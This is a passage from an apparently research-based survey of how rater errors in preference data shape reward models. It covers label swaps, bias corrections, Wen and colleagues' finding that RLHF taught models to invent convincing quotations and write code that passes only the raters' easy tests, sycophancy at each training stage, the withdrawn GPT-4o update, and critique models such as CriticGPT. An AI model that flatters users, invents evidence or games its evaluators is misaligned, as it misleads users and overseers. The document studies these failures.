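This result suggests that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater compared the answers carefully. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since the participants' original choices may have been good. Their explanations matched the swapped answer in only 21% of the swaps. In 34.5%, the explanation matched the answer they had actually chosen, so they seem to have been recalling that answer rather than reading the page. In the other 35.5%, it was too vague to match either. The page also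 showed only one answer, whereas many rating tools keep both in view.

The usual test of a reward model doesn't reliably reveal bad labels. Developers set aside some of the votes and measure how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 pairs after randomly swapping a fraction of the labels, then tested them on pairs with unchanged labels. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were swapped, and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

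The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy fell. The smaller model's gap halved when Wu had swapped 16.3% of the labels, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it stays the same until a gap changes sign.

The smaller gaps affected which answers best-of-N picked. Wu drew 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each damaged reward model pick one, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and vanished at 50%. Yet the damaged models' own scores for their picks kept rising with N, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The scores from the model trained on the original labels are also imperfect, because those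 labels contain mistakes too.

Swapping labels at random is a mild test, since raters are more likely to err on hard comparisons. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all their useful signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did far less harm. Random swaps also made the scores depend more on style. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

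Systematic errors are even harder to detect, because the votes set aside for testing contain them too. In the worked example with 30% detection, a reward model that always scores the confident wrong answer higher matches 56% of the test votes, while one that always scores the correct answer higher matches 44%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on these votes would keep the model that rewards the wrong answer.

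### Correcting the scores

Developers can correct for random flips if they know how common these are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that does this. Ordinary training tries to minimise a loss L, which is large when the model disagrees with a vote. The corrected version minimises

((1 - ε) × L(vote as recorded) - ε × L(vote reversed)) / (1 - 2ε)

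On average, this has the same effect as replacing A's recorded share of the votes, s, with (s - ε)/(1 - 2ε). With ε at 0.2, a share of 68% is corrected to 80%, which reverses the effect of the random clicks in the first example. At 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because votes that flip half the time carry no information.

The correction can amplify systematic errors. In the worked example with 30% detection, the correct answer won 44% of comparisons. If a developer mistook the errors for random flips and set ε to 0.2, the correction would lower that figure to 40%, and the reward model would favour the wrong answer more strongly.

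Systematic errors need a correction aimed at the particular bias. The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every word. Developers can also choose training data in which longer answers don't win more often, but it's easy to overcorrect. In Fein and colleagues' audit, DeBERTa favoured long answers to maths problems, while several newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalised them. These newer models scored a correct solution above a wrong one less often when the correct solution was wordy.

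Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation of an answer, which is a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over wordy correct answers and over concise correct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents wordiness. They then removed the part of each answer's representation along that direction before the reward model computed its score. In DeBERTa, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five reward models, average accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

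The same method reduced the reward models' penalty for hedging but didn't fix their bias toward agreeing with users. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the models side with mistaken users less often without also making them side with correct users less often or causing other problems. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so the bias seems to share a direction with a useful preference.

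For stated confidence, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on copies of the same answer with different ratings. It learned to score the confident copy higher if the answer was the chosen one in its pair, and the hesitant copy higher if it was the rejected one. Another version leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r - r̄)(c - 0.5)

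Here r is the score without the confidence rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If r̄ is 1, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.1 when it is 0.1. If the answer scores 0.5 instead, high confidence lowers the reward to 0.1 and low confidence raises it to 0.9.

In Leng and colleagues' tests, both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than ordinary RLHF did, without making the models less accurate. But both treat the chosen or high-scoring answer as the good one, without checking whether it is true. If raters chose a confident wrong answer, either method would reward the model for being confident about it.

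Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement. On questions where the user is wrong, the corrected reward is

r - λA

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

with m₁ and m₀ now the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. If agreeing answers all score 0.24 higher than corrections, λ is 0.24 at any β, and the two kinds of answer end up level. If scores vary within each kind, λ depends on β. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, the penalty would be 0.33 with β at 1 and zero with β at 2. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest to what uncorrected training would have produced. It doesn't remove any agreement that was there at the start.

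To use the penalty, a developer needs a way to detect when the model agrees with the user. A language model could probably do this, though Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit its mistakes. The penalty must also apply only when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true beliefs. This is harder, since the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and if raters could tell reliably, much of the bias wouldn't have arisen. Shapira and colleagues derived the formula but didn't train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

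A correction can work on its target and still cause problems elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that, at its strongest, cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

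They explain this as bias substitution. Reward models tend to give higher scores to longer and more confident answers, so a model that can no longer gain reward through length gains it through confidence instead. Hedges also add words, so a length penalty discourages them. However, the rise in confidence is small, and accuracy may have fallen for another reason, such as the model cutting reasoning it needed. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model.

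A developer who tested only the corrected reward model could easily miss such a shift. The test scores a fixed set of answers, while training moves the language model towards answers that the set may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results can come from a correction that works, shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, depending on the language model that developers then train. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

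They also retested a published correction for length. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and on one benchmark the correction made the four newer reward models penalise length within single prompts. With one of the corrected models, best-of-N accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

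Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction in best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the targeted bias. Developers also need to know whether the answers got better. They can check this on TriviaQA, which has an answer key, but for most open-ended questions the nearest substitute is another round of votes, which contains the same errors.

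## Whether training on ratings makes models more misleading

If a reward model scores confident wrong answers too highly, training on its scores should produce more of them. Testing whether people are then misled more often requires showing them answers from the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that training left the model about as accurate as before but made its wrong answers much more convincing. Other researchers later found that the training set-up had made this outcome likely.

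### Testing raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues' first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. They kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one from each question's four. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

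The researchers tried three sources of reward. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about such passages, which an earlier project had collected without a time limit, and another on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena's users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated raters instead. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests, regardless of how it did on the rest. This rule predicted raters' verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and nearly as well as another rater's verdicts did (0.63).

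Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork then judged the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The reading raters had the passage and three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary pace. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, so they had more reason to look for errors than most preference raters do. The researchers had also dropped candidates who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model.

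Accuracy barely changed under any of the rewards, but approval rose under all of them.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

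With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance on the reading task. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each row. That sample is small, but increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Most raters became less accurate, including nine of the ten who judged programs. They didn't put in less effort either. The reading raters used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

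As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy went up, and false acceptance rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. So the difference came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers changed

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more plausible. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, the model at first defended the wrong option with a loose argument about publishers' costs. After training, it defended the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage containing economic estimates, and a rater wrote that the statistics supported the answer. In other cases, the trained model selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer,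 so even a rater who checked them could be misled.

The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After training, they usually supported one option throughout, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to notice.

Raters tend to look first for common mistakes in programs, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. It also divided its programs into fewer functions and used more complicated loops and conditions. Raters had trouble following this code, so they relied on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and a wrong program could pass them all. In one example, a program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, and one written after training passed 26.8%. The rater could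 easily find the mistake in the earlier program, but the later one passed every test the rater wrote.

A model can become more misleading in this way without intending to deceive anyone. A program received the full reward if it passed every easy test, even if it failed hard ones, and received nothing otherwise. Training on that reward removes the errors that raters are likely to find and leaves the rest. Wen and colleagues also tried to identify wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

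### The missing passages

A second group of researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, examined its code and found that the reward models in the reading task scored answers using only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists the same inputs for the task-specific reward model. Without the passage, even an excellent reward model can only score an argument on how plausible it sounds.

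During training, the language model saw only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. The second group asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and in about 86 to 88% of cases they didn't. The model therefore had to guess most of the time, and could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. When the group repeated the original training, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

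The group then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full passages to both the model being trained and the reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also prompted the model to reason before answering and the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't appear in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

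These changes came at the same time, so the group tried to separate their effects by keeping the new model and prompts but again omitting some passages and shortening others. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement required the full passages. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the original decline also seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

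The original team replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They said that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also said that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception as such.

The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can look up one quotation or notice one contradiction, so her choices carry some information about accuracy, while a reward model without the passage has almost no such information. In the worked example of how rating errors enter the reward model, its detection rate would be near zero, and even a very slight preference for a confident style would make wrong answers score higher than correct ones.

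The second group didn't repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward, or the programming training, so its results don't change the measurements of raters' mistakes. But it is uncertain whether ordinary RLHF would produce models that mislead people this much.

The programming result is better supported, because the reward used in training resembled the way raters test programs. But the training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code regardless of what raters find hard to read.

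We also don't know how convincing the remaining errors were after the corrected training. Suppose the share of wrong answers that raters accepted had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, while the share of all answers that were wrong fell from 51% to 28%. Raters would then have accepted a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions, down from 24%, even though each error would have been harder to catch.

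### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Researchers can study how training affects sycophancy by testing models whose developers publish a version from each stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such model families. Each starts with a base model trained only to continue text. Developers then train it to imitate example answers (instruction tuning), and after that on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (preference training). OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also have a final stage that rewards the model for verifiable results.

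The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when its answers to maths and medical questions are met with increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the opinion test, which Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022, users describe themselves and their views before asking the model to take a side. The third test, ELEPHANT, covers advice and personal conflicts. A higher percentage means more sycophancy.

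| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
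| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high before preference training as they did after it. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, after preference training had ended.

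The 92% figure slightly understates the role of preference training, because a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 had 34.8 points of sycophancy after instruction tuning and 42.0 after preference training. Instruction tuning therefore still accounts for 83% of the total, but the 7.2 points added during preference training make up 17% of it rather than 8%.

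Yao and colleagues also found that the effect of preference training depends on the model. When a user simply objected to a correct answer, the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 gave in more often than any later version. OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, gave in more often after each training stage.

The base models Yao and colleagues tested rarely gave in, but those Yang and colleagues tested gave in to rebuttals more often than any later version in the same family. The difference may come from the tests, since SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, while a bare objection provides no reason to change an answer.

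Yao and colleagues also warn that fewer changed answers don't prove that a model gives less weight to the user. If a model initially gives its own answer twice the probability of the user's, a suggestion that shifts the odds by a factor of four toward the user's answer will make the model switch. If training raises the initial odds to ten to one, the same suggestion lowers them to 2.5 to one, so the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion had just as much influence. Greater confidence also makes the model harder to correct when it is wrong.

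### Who chose the preferred answers

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. But in at least two of their three model families, people didn't choose the preferred answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers made the pairs. GPT models judged the answers for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged about 125,000 pairs, and in another 125,000 the preferred answer was always the one by the large model Qwen3-32B, not the one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the remaining evidence against preference training therefore concerns the choices of AI systems and developers, and we can learn little from it about human raters.

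Blank and colleagues' own experiments show how much the source of the preference pairs can matter. They asked models 1,000 factual questions, challenged the correct answers in 11 ways, and counted how often the models changed to a wrong answer. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% after instruction tuning to 32% after preference training. On SycEval, the rise from preference training was only 3.3 points, but most of its rebuttals are more elaborate, and the model gave in to them 60.5% of the time even before that training.

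The increase came mainly from the pairs that followed the fixed rule. Training only on those pairs brought the rate to 35%. When the researchers swapped which answer in each pair was labeled as chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the labels caused the difference.

Direct preference optimisation, which the developers used, offers an explanation. If one model, C, writes every chosen answer and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is

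r = log(probability that C writes the answer / probability that R writes it)

Training on this reward favours whatever C does more often than R, even if the behaviour doesn't appear in the training pairs. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If the reward also applies to conversations where users object, giving in would add about log(22.5), or 3.1, to the reward. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became.

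The trained model became more sycophantic even though its preference pairs usually favoured correcting the user. A language model classified 5.93% of the chosen answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

If this carries over to human ratings, raters could make a model more sycophantic even if they don't prefer agreement. If they choose a capable model's answers because those are better written and more accurate, and that model also gives in easily, training on their choices could pass on both traits. An analysis like Sharma and colleagues', which looks for the features that lead raters to choose an answer, wouldn't detect this. But the effect should be weaker with human raters, because the pairs they compare usually come from many models or are two drafts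 by the same one. Even OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs, which drew on 23 models, produced less than half of the increase that the full set did.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier than Yang and colleagues' comparison can detect. Much of the text used for instruction tuning came from advanced models that had already gone through preference training, and a new model that imitates their answers may pick up habits that human ratings helped to create. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for such an influence by measuring how strongly a public dataset of human preferences activated the part of each model associated with sycophancy. The dataset activated it less than the models' own training data did. This is some evidence against the idea, but one public dataset can't represent the ratings that large companies collect privately.

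### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic involved feedback from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

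In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were too supportive and insincere. In a second account, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had also weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal.

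The accounts differ slightly on how new the reward was. The first describes thumbs feedback as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the second describes the reward as new in this update. They could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in another way. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward of this kind and said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

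In one test before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were good, but a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are sound. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because of the positive results from users.

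This makes thumbs data a plausible but unproven cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the cause, it would have had to train versions of the model with and without the extra reward and keep the other changes the same.

### How user feedback differs from paid ratings

Pressing thumbs-up is a different task from rating answers for pay. A user usually judges a single answer to her own question, with no alternative to compare it with. She follows no guidelines, doesn't have to explain her rating, and can ignore the buttons. People who feel strongly about an answer are probably more likely to rate it. If ChatGPT tells a user that she was right to quit her job, she may press thumbs-up because of how she felt when she read the answer, long before she knows whether the advice was good.

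Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions. Paid raters have less of a personal stake, and a company can tell them to check facts first. They may not do so, but the instruction gives the company a way to influence what their choices measure. Chatbot Arena users showed a much stronger preference for answers that validate invalid moral claims than Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

User feedback has advantages, though. It comes from real problems, and a user who runs the code or tries the recipe may find an error that a rater who has only a minute would miss. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company could ask users again a week later whether the advice had worked, which would reward flattery less and could reveal mistakes that nobody noticed at first.

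The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence against paid raters. It may even slightly favour them, because if the main reward signal drew on their choices, the model became more sycophantic when those choices had less weight.

### Separating the possible causes

Shapira and colleagues' theorem, together with the mild bias towards agreement in preference datasets, suggests that training on ratings makes models more sycophantic. Llama 2's assertiveness fits a similar pattern. But Shapira and colleagues note that most earlier evidence on the effects of RLHF is observational, and often can't show whether the reward, the training method or their combination is responsible.

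The two most informative experiments changed the reward and kept the rest of the training much the same. Wen and colleagues' models misled raters far more when the reward was imperfect than when it measured true correctness. Blank and colleagues' model became more or less sycophantic depending on which answers they labelled as chosen. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that a poor training signal can make models misleading or sycophantic. But neither shows that ordinary human ratings are such a signal, because neither used them as the reward. Wen and colleagues' rewards for the reading task were calculated without access to the facts, and their reward for the programming task was a rule. Blank and colleagues labelled answers according to which model had written them.

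How misleading a model becomes probably depends on how many errors raters catch and how much the model can gain by being right. When raters can check answers and the model can work them out, it is easier to earn reward by being accurate than by misleading raters, as the rerun with full passages suggests. The risk is greater on questions where both are close to guessing, because the model can then win more votes by improving its arguments than by improving its answers.

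A direct test would have two groups of raters choose between the same pairs of answers. One group would work at the usual speed, and the other would have sources, plenty of time and the correct answers. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each group's choices, with equal optimisation pressure, and ask new raters to judge the wrong answers from both copies. If the copy trained on hurried choices fooled the new raters more often, the quality of the ratings would be the cause. If both copies fooled them equally often, and more often than the starting model did, careful rating wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem. Even raters who know the facts may prefer better-written answers, and so teach the model to write more convincingly when it is wrong.

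## AI assistance for raters and AI judges in their place

Wen and colleagues' raters accepted many wrong answers because they couldn't find the errors in the time they had. A language model can read a long passage in seconds, so researchers have tried using one to point out possible errors for raters to check. People usually find more errors with this help, but there is much less evidence that they choose the right answer more often. Developers also use language models to replace raters altogether.

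### How a critique model helps a rater

A critique model takes a question and an answer and writes a list of possible faults. For answer B about Sweden, it might write that the switch happened in 1967, not 1963, and that traffic didn't stop before dawn. The rater then has two specific claims to check instead of a whole answer. She looks up both, confirms that the year is wrong, and dismisses the second complaint because traffic did stop. She chooses A, and her choice goes into the preference data like any other.

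Having an AI point out faults saves a rater effort only if checking a fault is easier than finding it. This is true of a wrong year, but less true of a complaint that the fourteenth step of a proof doesn't follow, because the rater may need as much expertise to check the complaint as to spot the gap herself.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the idea at OpenAI. They had people write summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting was, and criticisms of a model's summaries. They trained a language model to imitate both. People also judged whether the model's criticisms were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements so it could put its most promising criticisms first.

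In the main experiment, people wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Those with help saw up to eight criticisms by the model and could adopt or edit them. For some passages, another person had deliberately written a misleading summary with a fault that was hard to spot. People found this fault 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the improvement is probably real.

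The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The share they judged valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), but the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The number of invalid criticisms therefore rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. A rater who believes an invalid criticism may mark down a good answer.

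People also scored the model's summaries lower with help, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without it. But Saunders and colleagues didn't measure whether help changed which of two answers people preferred. They had first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

A critique model is meant to help raters find errors they would miss, but training one on human ratings runs into the same problem. A rater who can't find the bug in a program can't easily tell whether a critique has found it, and may prefer a critique that merely sounds thorough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) got around this by planting bugs in the programs. They used this method to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 for criticising code.

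Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. Their instructions were to check that an existing critique model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what was wrong with it. A reward model learned to score critiques from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

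Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critique models trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

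The researchers also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. The table compares the three arrangements on bugs that an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's code.

| Who wrote the critique | Completeness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
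| Person editing CriticGPT's draft | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

So the person helped mainly by removing false alarms. When other contractors compared the critiques, they preferred CriticGPT's to an unaided person's 62.8% of the time, and the edited drafts to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the second result as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without it 60% of the time. But the figure measures how often contractors preferred a critique, not how often anyone labelled an answer correctly. McAleese and colleagues themselves warn that style can affect such preferences. The test included only bugs that a person had already caught, so it can't show how well CriticGPT finds the ones that people miss.

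In a separate experiment, the researchers directly measured how often contractors picked the working program from a pair. One program had passed a hard competition problem's tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the model didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs hard enough to challenge people, and they suspect that a single critique wasn't enough to find the bugs.

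This test is the closest to a preference rater's task, because participants chose between two answers and the researchers knew which was right. The critiques didn't help people choose, which shows that a critique model can do well on planted bugs and still be no help on answers selected for being hard to tell apart. RLHF also selects answers that raters find convincing. Later models are much better at finding bugs, so their critiques may improve choices.

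### False alarms

A critique that makes more complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by drawing 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + k × n

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and k is a number that the developer sets. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With k at 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, and the short critique wins. With k at 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, and the long one wins.

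The researchers don't know which value of k would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately for each value, which they considered too expensive.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI approaches the same choice for a tool that reviews programmers' code. A comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

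P(correct) × benefit of catching the bug - cost of checking - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a critique model's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is worth showing if it has at least a 27% chance of being right. If checking takes half an hour, the chance has to be at least 60%. Preference raters have little time for checking, so they probably need a model that raises few false alarms, even if it misses more errors.

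### Highlighted errors with a time limit

Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*, tested AI assistance under time pressure closer to what raters face. Their tool compares a summary with its source. It highlights unsupported words, suggests replacements, and links each summary sentence to the relevant parts of the source.

Participants had three minutes to find the errors in each summary of a news article. They checked 96 summaries, half of them with the tool. They found 62.2% of the erroneous words without it and 79.4% with it, a statistically significant difference.

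Only four people took part, whom the researchers had chosen as the best of 23 candidates in a trial. Less careful people might benefit more from the tool because they miss more errors, or they might ignore it and benefit less. Also, a language model had planted the errors because the original summaries contained too few. Participants got the highlights and source links together, so the links alone might account for much of the improvement.

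In another test, on summaries with their original errors, the tool highlighted about 40% of the erroneous words, and 95% of the words it highlighted were wrong. A person who relied only on the highlights would rarely mark a correct word as wrong but would miss most of the errors. The share of erroneous words the tool caught ranged from 55% in summaries of news articles to 23% in summaries of personal stories from Reddit.

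The olympiad judges who graded proofs for Dekoninck and colleagues said that o4-mini's lists of possible problems also made them faster, but the researchers never randomly withheld the lists to test how much they helped. They did check whether the lists had drawn the judges towards o4-mini's opinions, by having o4-mini give its own verdicts on the proofs. How often the judges agreed with those verdicts didn't change significantly after the lists were introduced.

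That is reassuring about bias but casts some doubt on the lists' benefit. If the lists had led judges to many real errors they would otherwise have missed, their verdicts should also have moved closer to o4-mini's. The lists may have saved the judges time without changing many verdicts.

### When the help is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that people may trust the help too much. In 2023, Si and colleagues found that a language model's explanations helped people verify claims, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with CriticGPT, whose invented bugs sometimes led trainers to mislabel answers.

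A rater can also rely too much on what a critique leaves out. Suppose she finds 60% of errors on her own, and a critique model points out 50%. If she confirms those and searches for the rest as carefully as before, she finds 80% in total. If she checks only the listed faults, she finds 50%, which is worse than having no help. In general, if the model points out a share t of the errors and the rater finds a share h of the others, she finds

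t + (1 - t)h

In this example, the help is worthwhile only if she finds at least 20% of the errors that the model missed. That may be harder than it sounds, because the errors a model misses are probably more difficult to find than average.

Raters who use the same critique model will tend to miss the same errors. Without help, one rater may know the date of the Swedish switch and another may not, so their votes partly correct each other. If the critique model doesn't flag 1963 as wrong and the raters all trust it, their votes agree and the reward model learns a systematic error. McAleese and colleagues cite this as a reason that labels made with a critique model's help could make RLHF worse, even if each rater catches more errors.

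The risk is greater when the critique model is closely related to the model that wrote the answer. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained model, and Saunders and colleagues used a single model for both jobs so that the critic could detect any mistake that the writer could detect. But a critic like this can't correct a falsehood that both models learned. It may also fail to explain a fault that it can detect. This often happened with flawed summaries in Saunders and colleagues' tests, and they found no clear sign that it was less of a problem for larger models.

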